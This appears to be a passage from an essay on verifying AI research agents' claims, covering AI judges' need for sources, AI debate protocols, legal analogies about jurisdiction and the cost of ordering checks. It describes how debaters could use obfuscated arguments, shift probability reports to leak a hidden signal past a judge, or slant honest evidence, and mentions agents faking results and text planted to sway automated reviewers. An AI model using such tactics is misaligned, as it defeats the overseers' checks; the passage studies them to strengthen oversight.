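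Courts mostly make the person who files a document responsible for checking it. Connecticut's judges now require anyone who uses generative AI to verify the citations, authorities and evidence it produces, and threaten penalties that can end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires human review of every filing that uses AI. These duties work because a lawyer who breaks them can lose a case or a career. A research agent risks no such loss when it says it has checked its figures, so its operator should check them.

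The notice requirement in the redraft of Rule 707 also carries over to AI debate. Each debater should receive the other's exhibits before the judge does, with enough time and computing power to test them. If a debater can introduce a new log in its last turn, the opponent has no chance to check whether the log came from a different test set.

Submissions can also contain text meant to sway an automated reviewer, so the operator must keep them separate from the reviewer's instructions.

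### Verified quotations in AI debate

The simplest source check compares a quotation with the original. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine et al., 2024), an early test of AI debate, used this check. A judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question without seeing the passage. Two AI debaters could read the passage and quote from it as they defended their assigned answers over three rounds. A program marked each quotation as verified if the same words appeared in the passage.

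After a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without a debate, they scored 48% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure the whole debate, not the quotation check alone, and the models are now old.

Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On reading tasks where the judge could not see the passage, judges did better with debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information, such as mathematics. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters giving the judge parts of a source it cannot see.

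An exact-match check would have caught the invented citations in the Quebec arbitration award, but it cannot catch a genuine quotation that misleads. For example, a debater might quote the line "final accuracy: 74%" from a log when the next line shows that the score comes from the training images. Showing the judge a few lines on either side, or letting the opponent add the omitted line, would help. Neither would stop a debater from swaying the judge through style, as in the Brown University study.

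### When the judge cannot see the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge needs the source by changing only what the judge was given. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

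The table shows results from several of their tests, which used different datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|
| The true source, added to the text under review | Balanced accuracy rose from 57–59% to 78–80% across three judges |
| A plausible but wrong document of the same length | False complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer |
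| A correct reference summary instead of the source | Balanced accuracy of 55%, against 57% with neither |
| The true source among ten irrelevant documents | The share of errors found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points |
| The most relevant 11% of the source | The judge found 98% as many errors as with the whole source |

A better judge did not make up for a missing source. The three judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it. The harm from the wrong document fits the evidence on relevance, where nearly relevant material did more harm than obviously unrelated material.

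One test measured the effects of four inputs separately. The source accounted for the whole gain in detection, raising the share of errors the judge found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements reduced false complaints the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the question neither improved detection nor reduced false complaints.

Kumar and colleagues also let an AI system revise its work after reading a judge's complaints. On a test of following instructions, the system initially met 84% of the requirements. It met 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when told only to revise, with no feedback. Few operators would hide the whole task from a judge, but feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did nearly as much damage. A research agent that rewrites its report to satisfy a judge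 that hasn't seen the logs could likewise make a correct report worse.

The practical findings deserve more trust than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues derived predictions from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and wrote them down before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 specific predictions they tested met the standard they had set.

These results need not conflict with those of Khan and colleagues, whose judges did well without reading the passage. Those judges saw verified quotations chosen by two opponents, and they only had to pick between two answers, one of which was always right. If a tenth of a source is nearly enough, a few good quotations may be enough too. But debaters select the text most likely to help them win, whereas Kumar and colleagues selected the text nearest to the claims.

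A judge that cannot see the source should therefore not rule on whether a text is accurate. It can still point out an internal contradiction, such as a report that gives the difference between 74 and 71 as five. Where a question has a single correct answer, the judge can sometimes use that answer in place of the source, and in these tests it helped. Otherwise, the judge should return "source missing" and name what it needs. For the new training method, it needs at least the parts of the logs that record the test set, the number of training steps and the scores.

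## Objections to the form of an argument in AI debate

A judge can have reliable evidence for every step it checks and still accept a false conclusion, because the one bad step may be among thousands it had no time to check. Recursive debate is meant to address this problem. One debater splits its claim into sub-claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. The method depends on the second debater knowing which sub-claim to attack.

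### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. To qualify, a judge had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters changed the meaning of a word between rounds, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had not seen the later rounds. But they could not stop a debater from defending a false answer with a long argument that contained a few wrong steps when neither side could tell which steps were wrong. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

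Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. Of these 1,000 claims, 999 are true. Finding the false one means finding the factor, which would take an impractical amount of computing, so the honest debater can only pick an interval at random. If it picks the right one, its opponent divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The honest debater has one chance in a million of picking the right interval in both rounds.

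Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works for any false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second statement is false, because *F* is false. Otherwise, the first is false. The debater can split each statement in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

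The research agent could do this with its training method. Suppose the method does nothing, but the agent claims that the extra training steps did not help and that, if they didn't, the method must have caused the gain. The first claim is false if longer training caused the gain, and the second is false if the gain was luck. An opponent might be sure that the method is worthless without knowing which claim to attack.

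An honest argument can look the same to a judge as one with a hidden error. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

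A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience with similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would defeat a well-prepared opponent.

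The form of an argument is visible even when nobody can find the false statement in it. The factoring argument has 1,000 parts, and an error in any one of them would overturn the conclusion. A judge can work this out without knowing whether any part is true. As with a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the claimant's statements as given and considers what follows from them.

### Prover-estimator debate

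*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has the second debater estimate probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. In this protocol, which first appeared in 2025, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

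Alice earns a reward in each round if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. Suppose Bob gave a sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 60%. Alice gains in proportion to the 30-point gap if she had said that 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if she had said it was too low.

Bob can answer the factoring argument by saying that each of the 1,000 statements has a 99.9% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Alice cannot find the false statement either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that statement is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

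But a dishonest Bob can give the same answer to an honest argument. If Alice has 1,000 true statements and needs all of them, he can again say that exactly one is false. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but his estimate for each statement is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice has little to gain by continuing. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects Alice's argument in both.

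An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Let ε be the largest probability of error in any one sub-claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related to one another,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument that needs all of its 1,000 statements has a ρ of 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

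The corrected theorem still has practical limits. It guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. The bound on the computation Bob needs grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim, so the bound is useful only when Alice splits a claim into a few parts. The proof also shows that Bob has a good strategy but gives no usable way to find it, because its procedure requires the correct answers.

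In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair on reading-comprehension questions, starting with models of one billion parameters. A stronger model judged the final sub-claims. The agents did not learn to reason truthfully, and instead either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that revealed nothing. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what agents can learn by trial and error. They may be right, but the models were very small, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about how capable models would behave.

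### The October 2026 protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's estimates with a calculation. Their group includes the three researchers who corrected the earlier theorem. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers are correct and support it". The debate then works as follows:

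1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her original answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
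5. Alice splits that sub-claim in turn, and the process repeats for a fixed number of levels.
6. A human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's and loses if it does not.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and the agreed rule specifies this. He never has to know whether a sub-claim is true.

### Measuring sensitivity

The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. A "sensitive block" is a set of sub-claims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. If there are many sensitive blocks with little overlap, an error could be in many different places, and ρ is high.

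To calculate ρ, Bob gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) and makes the total as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*), summed over all sensitive blocks

subject to *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 for every block, and Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain any given sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says that three sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all three. Each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is 3. If the conclusion needs only a majority, it takes two errors to change it. Each sub-claim belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair can have a weight of only ½, and ρ is 1.5.

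This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and every linear program has a matching "dual" problem with the same solution value. Here the dual gives a weight *t*(*i*) to each sub-claim instead of each block:

ρ = min Σ *t*(*i*), summed over all sub-claims

subject to *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 for every sub-claim, and Σ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in any given sensitive block.

Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of her errors with probability at least 1/ρ.

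For an irregular rule, the number of possible blocks can double with each added sub-claim, which may make the calculation slow. The calculation is easy for a majority vote because every supporting item counts equally.

### The example of 99 papers

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. A majority is 50 papers, so if she says that 66 support the assumption, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them for there to be no majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of being one she is wrong about.

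If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the conclusion. Each of the 50 papers then has a weight of 1, ρ is 50, and checking one paper at random might find the error only one time in 50.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
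| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

A few extra supporting papers can affect whether Alice loses immediately. With a limit of 4, she would if she relied on 60 papers but not if she relied on 66.

The benefit grows with the number of levels. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts and the debate has three levels, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgments. With a ρ of 4 at each level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. If the operator runs the debate 191 times, the chance of catching Alice at least once is at least 95%. If each judgment takes ten minutes, that is about 32 hours of work instead of about 80 years.

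### What the protocol guarantees

An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim and can find a split of each claim that stays within the limit. If her original answer is wrong, she loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels, whatever strategy she uses. This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Bob can follow the same procedure against any opponent, whereas an estimator's winning strategy may depend on how Alice plays.

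The sensitivity limit alone does not rule out obfuscated arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater splits each statement into two and needs both, so ρ is 2 at each level and the argument passes every check. But after ten levels, Bob's chance of having followed the error is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An operator therefore has to limit the number of levels as well as ρ, and provide enough runs for those limits.

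Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better within their framework. Suppose ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels and the final questions are all different. To be right at least 90% of the time, Bob and the judge must ask the source of human judgment at least 52 questions (0.8 × 64, rounded up). This holds even if they can see the entire argument and choose each question after hearing the previous answers. In general, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*, as it does in the protocol.

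The proof assumes that human judgment is a "black box", meaning that Bob and the judge can ask a person questions but cannot inspect how the person reaches the answers. Knowing something about how people judge might therefore allow a more efficient protocol. Li and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to read human judgment like computer code, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

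The framework also treats the human's final answer as correct. If judges make independent mistakes in 1% of runs, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. So the operator could not reject her answer after a single loss, and would have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected from human error alone, which would take more runs.

### Comparison with objections in court

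American courts also let a party object to the form of a question or a document before anyone considers whether its content is true. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyer asks the baker, "Did you read the manual, and did you follow it?" Her lawyer can object that this is two questions in one, so a "no" would be unclear. The judge can uphold the objection without knowing what she did with the manual. A defendant who receives a complaint too vague to answer can likewise ask the court to order a clearer one.

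In court, the opposing party usually has to raise the objection and say what is wrong, although judges sometimes act on their own. The protocol also relies on the opponent, Bob, but he routinely checks every split. If he forgot, he could still pick a sub-claim, but his chance of finding an error might be much lower than the operator expected.

Bob can prove his objection more conclusively than a lawyer can prove that a question is confusing, since two judges may disagree about whether it is. Bob only has to list sensitive blocks and weights that add up to more than the limit. For the 50 papers, he can show that each paper is a sensitive block by itself, and anyone can check the sum. The operator exercises discretion in choosing the limit before the debate.

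Courts and AI debate differ most in their penalties. The manufacturer's lawyer can ask the two questions separately, and courts often let a plaintiff repair a defective complaint. In the debate, Alice loses outright, even if her answer was correct and she could have defended it with a better argument.

Making Alice lose when her split fails the check is reasonable during training, because it gives her a reason to look for less fragile arguments. She also knows the limit and can calculate ρ before she speaks. The rule makes less sense when a laboratory wants an answer to a particular question. The laboratory could then let Alice replace a failed split before Bob picks a sub-claim. This would not weaken the protection against false answers, because any split that passes still gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error. Limiting her to a few attempts would prevent endless delay. Letting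 her replace the split after Bob's choice would be a mistake, because she could escape whenever he picked a sub-claim with an error.

### When failure means no answer

If Alice loses because her argument was too sensitive, her answer may still be true, just as a legal claim may be valid even though a court dismissed it before reaching the merits.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on debate treats unstable questions this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage research inside the company, for example by faking results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one would have to show that training has taught the agent to debate well, that good debating leads to mostly correct answers, that this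 continues after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which returns no answer if a question has no stable argument. The agent is then less useful, but it has not given the company a false result. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would be of little use if this happened for a large share of the relevant questions, and they had no evidence yet on whether stability would hold. They also did not know how to ensure that an agent tries its best during training instead of deliberately avoiding certain strategies. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

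The company needs a default for questions that get no answer, as it does when an AI judge abstains for lack of confidence. If the company runs code whenever the debate finds no problem, an unstable question has the same effect as a false "yes".

The company will also face pressure to raise the limit when too many questions fail. It can do this safely if it pays for the additional runs. With three levels, raising ρ from 4 to 10 increases the runs needed from 191 to 2,995 for a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

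### How many real questions would pass?

Nobody seems to have measured this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law, but not in mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a proof. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest. The checker would remove many of the most fragile steps from the debate, since it can check thousands of lines without sampling.

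Barnes and Christiano's experiments are less encouraging. They used physics questions, and even the honest arguments depended on many statements. Perhaps the debaters could have made sturdier arguments by combining independent lines of evidence, but the experiments did not test this.

The chance that one run catches a false conclusion depends heavily on how many necessary conditions the argument has and how they are arranged. The laboratory's claim about the training method needs at least four: that both groups of models trained on the same images, that they trained for the same number of steps, that none of the images were test images, and that the reported scores are correct. Since the conclusion needs all four, ρ is 4. If three independent checks all support each condition, and a majority would be enough, ρ at the next level is 1.5. One run would then have at least a 1 in 6 chance of catching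 a false conclusion, which is easily high enough to be practical. For an argument with five necessary conditions at each of six levels, the chance would be only 1 in 15,625.

A short argument with a few necessary conditions can pass, and so can a long one if its evidence overlaps. A research agent can sometimes make a fragile argument sturdier by running more experiments, just as 66 supporting papers make a better case than 50, but not if the evidence does not exist. When 50 out of 99 papers support a claim, an accurate description of the literature is unstable however it is worded.

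The agreed rule also needs scrutiny. A majority of published papers may favour a drug because journals prefer to publish positive results. Every sub-claim about an individual paper could then be true while the conclusion that the drug works is false. The guarantee assumes that the rule gives the right answer whenever its inputs are right, and a low ρ is no evidence that it does.

### Honest moves that serve another aim

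Even when Alice's answer is correct and her argument is stable, she can choose among many possible arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can use this freedom for a purpose unrelated to the question. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can do so truthfully with evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked the debater to prove and the opponent had no reason to dispute.

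This differs from winning a debate through style, as in the Brown University study, because the verdict here is right. A research agent could do the same by using examples that make a rival team look careless to prove that the team's method fails.

Holland and colleagues analysed the problem in an earlier debate protocol, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation and Bob can challenge a report that looks inaccurate. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because both sides estimate the probabilities from samples. Alice can therefore shift all her reports slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, the probability that the judge accepts her claim stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its normal value, but the information she reveals can still accumulate over many steps.

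This channel appears to be narrow. Even in the most favourable case the theorem covers, each shift must be smaller than about 0.04 percentage points, and it guarantees substantial disclosure only after roughly millions of steps. As the bridge example shows, a debater that chooses among arguments in ordinary language has far more freedom, but Holland and colleagues did not measure how much it could convey.

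Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge either a single report or the average of Alice's recent errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps but a constant shift does not, so checking 100 steps together can detect a shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step. In their analysis, an unbiased Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more work, and a debater might keep the average close to zero by varying the direction of its shifts according to a code.

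Holland and colleagues also mention restricting access to the transcript. In the bridge case, the people deciding whether to close the bridge could receive only the verdict, and a separate investigation could look into the cause. They would not see the debater's hints, but they also couldn't check the reasoning, so someone else would need to audit the full transcript.

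## The order of checks, who decides them, and the cost of wrong dismissals

For every claim from its research agent, a laboratory could check the scope, who is asking, whether the question has defects, the quality of the evidence and, in a debate, the form of the argument. Every check costs money and will sometimes reject a good claim, so the laboratory has to decide which checks to run first, who should run them and which to drop.

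### Jurisdiction before the merits

Federal courts have a firm rule about one part of the order, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). An environmental group sued a manufacturer that had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals but had caught up before the suit. The case therefore raised a merits question, whether the statute allows lawsuits over purely past violations, and a threshold question, whether the group had standing.

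Several appeals courts would have felt free to start with the statute. They skipped hard questions about their own jurisdiction when the merits were easier and the same side would win either way, a practice called "hypothetical jurisdiction". Stillman (2016), in *Hypothetical Statutory Jurisdiction and the Limits of Federal Judicial Power*, notes that this often appears more efficient. Working through a difficult jurisdictional problem seems like wasted effort if the plaintiff is going to lose anyway.

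The Supreme Court rejected the practice. A court without jurisdiction has no power to declare what a law means, so it can only note the defect and dismiss the case. *Jurisdictional Avoidance* (Kulp, 2021) quotes the Court's statement that hypothetical jurisdiction produces only a "hypothetical judgment", which amounts to an advisory opinion. The Court then held that the group lacked standing, because nothing the group had asked for would remedy its injury, and left the question about the statute open.

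Justice Stephen Breyer (1998), writing separately in the same case, agreed that courts should "often and typically" decide standing first, but he would not have made the order compulsory. Most lower courts kept some flexibility too. According to Stillman, they read the decision narrowly, and many went on assuming jurisdiction when the doubt came from a statute and not from the Constitution. Thomas (2023), in *Waleski v. Montgomery, McCracken, Walker & Rhoads, LLP*, argued for himself and two other justices that this is hard to reconcile with *Steel Co.*

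The dispute returned in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled in *Mullin v. Doe* against Haitians challenging the end of their temporary protection from deportation. Four justices thought a court could skip the question of jurisdiction when deciding on interim relief (an order that applies while a lawsuit continues), because such a decision only predicts who will win. Two justices who otherwise joined the majority did not join that part, so it lacks the force of a majority ruling. Vladeck objects in *235. Hypothetical Jurisdiction in Mullin v. Doe* that even a prediction about the merits is a statement about what the law means, which the court may have no power to make.

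Vladeck also cites a calculation by another law professor, Will Baude. If a plaintiff has a 71% chance of establishing jurisdiction and a 71% chance of winning on the merits, and the two are independent, the chance of doing both is only about 50%. The same problem arises for an AI judge that is unsure of its scope. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be within scope, and the judge is right 90% of the time on claims within scope but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on claims outside it. Its verdict is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, which is below the 90% that the laboratory requires for an approval, even though both 90% figures meet that requirement.

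### Choosing among threshold grounds

The rule in *Steel Co.* governs only whether jurisdiction or the merits comes first. In *Ruhrgas AG v. Marathon Oil Co.* (1999, reproduced on FindLaw), an American oil company sued a German gas buyer in Texas over a North Sea gas project, and the buyer moved the case to federal court. The court's power over this kind of dispute was a difficult and novel question, but its power over the German company was much easier to decide because the company had few links to Texas. Those links included three meetings in Houston, and the trial judge found no evidence that the company had done anything wrong there.

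The trial judge dismissed the case on the easier ground. The Supreme Court unanimously approved of considering that ground first, holding that there is "no unyielding jurisdictional hierarchy". It added that judges should normally start with subject-matter jurisdiction, since the question is usually simple and ruling on it promptly shows respect for the state courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sinochem International Co. Ltd. v. Malaysia International Shipping Corp.* (2007) went further. Sinochem, a Chinese importer, had persuaded a Chinese court to seize a ship by alleging that its Malaysian owner had backdated a shipping document. The owner sued in Pennsylvania, claiming that Sinochem had misled the Chinese court. The American court would have needed an expensive exchange of evidence to find out whether it had power over Sinochem, so it dismissed the case on the ground that the Chinese courts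 were a much better place to hear it. The Supreme Court approved, holding that a judge may take "the less burdensome course" when jurisdiction is hard to determine and another threshold ground clearly favours dismissal.

Both judges could choose the easier question because neither answer would decide who was right about the gas project or the ship.

### Threshold checks that depend on the merits

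This rule requires courts to separate threshold questions from the merits, which is often hard. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell v. Hood* (1946), people connected with a group called Mankind United alleged that FBI agents had imprisoned them and searched their homes without warrants, and they sought damages for violations of their constitutional rights. No statute provided for such damages, and the Supreme Court had never decided whether a court could award them without one. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

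The Supreme Court reversed. Whether the law provides a remedy is part of the merits, so a court needs jurisdiction even to decide that there is none. If the plaintiffs would win on one reading of the Constitution and lose on another, the court has jurisdiction to choose between them. A court can still dismiss for lack of jurisdiction if the federal claim is only a pretext for getting into federal court or is "wholly insubstantial and frivolous".

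Two dissenters argued that plaintiffs should not be able to create jurisdiction by asserting a remedy that no law gives to anyone. But the claim was not hopeless, since in another case, in 1971, the Supreme Court allowed damages against federal agents for an unlawful search.

An operator can draw the line for an AI judge in the same place. If the judge tests whether a claim "sounds credible" as part of a scope check, it is already judging the merits, and with less evidence than it would have in the full procedure. At the threshold, the judge should reject a claim on the merits only if the claim fails on any reading, for example because the research agent reports a five-point gain from 71% to 74%. Any arguable claim should go to a full ruling. The stated reason for a dismissal also matters, because if the judge returns "outside scope" when it doubts the result, the agent's team will look for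 another judge instead of running the better experiment it needs.

### The cheapest order

When the order of the checks isn't fixed, an operator can calculate which order costs least. Suppose a log check looks for missing information, costs $3 and rejects 60% of claims. A label check compares the agent's description with its code, costs $1 and rejects 10%. Assume that the results are independent and that a claim that fails one check skips the other.

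The log check should go first, even though it costs more than the label check. With the log check first, every claim costs $3 and the 40% that pass cost another $1, for an average of $3.40. With the label check first, every claim costs $1 and the 90% that pass cost another $3, for an average of $3.70.

In general, let *c* be a check's cost and *q* the share of claims it rejects. Running check 1 before check 2 is cheaper when

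*c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ < *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁

which simplifies to *c*₁/*q*₁ < *c*₂/*q*₂. This ratio is the cost per rejection, here $5 for the log check and $10 for the label check. With more than two checks, swapping any neighbouring pair that is out of order lowers the cost, so the cheapest sequence runs from the lowest ratio to the highest.

The rule can mislead if the checks overlap. If every claim that fails the label check also fails the log check, the label check adds nothing. The laboratory should then drop it, which cuts the cost to $3. The operator should therefore measure each check's rejection rate on the claims that reach it.

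Stopping at the first failure also means that some claims are returned twice. If the checks are independent, 6% of claims fail both. A team whose claim fails the log check first will repair the logs and resubmit before learning that the claim also fails the label check. Running the label check on every claim, even after it fails the log check, costs an extra 60 cents per claim and prevents a second return for 6% of claims, or $10 per return avoided. That is probably worthwhile if each return delays a research team by a day.

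### Why courts use a different order

Courts also try to save effort, as *Sinochem* shows. But the formula treats all rejections as equal, and their legal effects differ. A ruling on the merits usually ends the claim for good and may guide later cases, while a plaintiff who loses on jurisdiction can often go to a state court. A judge who chose the ground that was easier to decide could therefore change what the plaintiff can do next, even if the same side won either way.

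An AI system can divide its checks in a similar way. Among checks that all return a claim for repair, it can start with those that take the least effort per rejection. But it should check scope before the merits even if that takes more effort per rejection, because the laboratory uses the scope to decide how far to trust the verdict. An AI judge that skips the scope check because the claim is obviously wrong is relying on a merits judgement that it may not be qualified to make.

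An exception is reasonable for errors that anyone can verify, such as the claimed five-point gain from 71% to 74%. No court's authority is at stake, so the AI judge can point out the mistake without settling a difficult question about its scope, as long as it records that the scope is undecided. This should seldom be necessary, since a program can usually check the scope for less than a cent.

### How wrong dismissals add up

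If five checks each pass 95% of sound claims and their mistakes are independent, only about 77% (0.95⁵) of sound claims pass all five. The laboratory would wrongly dismiss 226 of every 1,000. To keep wrong dismissals to 5% in total, each check would have to pass about 99% of sound claims. The laboratory would dismiss fewer sound claims if the checks tended to make mistakes about the same ones, and only 50 of every 1,000 if all five made exactly the same mistakes.

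A check can also do badly because few claims are defective. Suppose a check catches 90% of defective claims and wrongly dismisses 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are defective | Right dismissals | Wrong dismissals | Share of dismissals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

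When fewer than about 5.3% of claims are defective, most of the check's dismissals are wrong. An operator who tested the check on equal numbers of sound and defective claims would see excellent results and no sign of this problem.

Earlier checks remove many of the defects, so a larger share of the dismissals made by later checks are wrong. In the second row, 10 defective claims and 855 sound ones pass. A second check for the same defects, equally accurate but with independent errors, would dismiss nine claims rightly and 43 wrongly. It may still be worth running if a missed defect is dangerous enough, but its value depends on where it comes in the sequence.

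### When a check is worth running

Counting dismissals ignores the fact that some errors cost more than others. Let

- *p* be the share of claims that are defective
- *s* the share of defective claims that the check catches
- *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly dismisses
- *k* the cost of the check
- *M* the cost of a merits ruling
- *A* the average harm from a false admission, beyond the cost of the ruling
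- *D* the harm from a false dismissal.

Each defective claim the check catches saves the laboratory *M* + *A*. Each sound claim it wrongly dismisses causes harm *D* but also saves the cost of a ruling. The check is therefore worth running when

*ps*(*M* + *A*) > *k* + (1 − *p*)*f*(*D* − *M*)

Suppose the check costs $1 and a merits ruling requires a $2,000 rerun. A defective claim that gets through has a one in ten chance of causing a wrong approval, which wastes $20,000, so *A* is $2,000. Losing a sound method costs $5,000. If 2% of claims are defective, the left side is 0.018 × $4,000 = $72 and the right side is $1 + 0.049 × $3,000 = $148, so the $1 check loses the laboratory an average of $76 per claim. If 30% are defective, the check gains the laboratory $974 per claim. It breaks even when about 4% of claims are defective.

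The result also depends heavily on whether a wrong dismissal can be reversed. Suppose the team can point out the mistake and get its ruling after a delay that costs $50. The laboratory still pays for the rerun, so *D* is $2,050, and the right side falls from $148 to about $3.50. The check is then clearly worth running even if only 2% of claims are defective.

This assumes that every wrongly dismissed team returns and gets through the second time. If some give up, the laboratory loses their methods, and the check is worth running only if at least 53% return. In the Federal Judicial Center's research, plaintiffs amended a dismissed complaint in 64% of cases, which is not much higher.

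### Who decides whether a judge may rule

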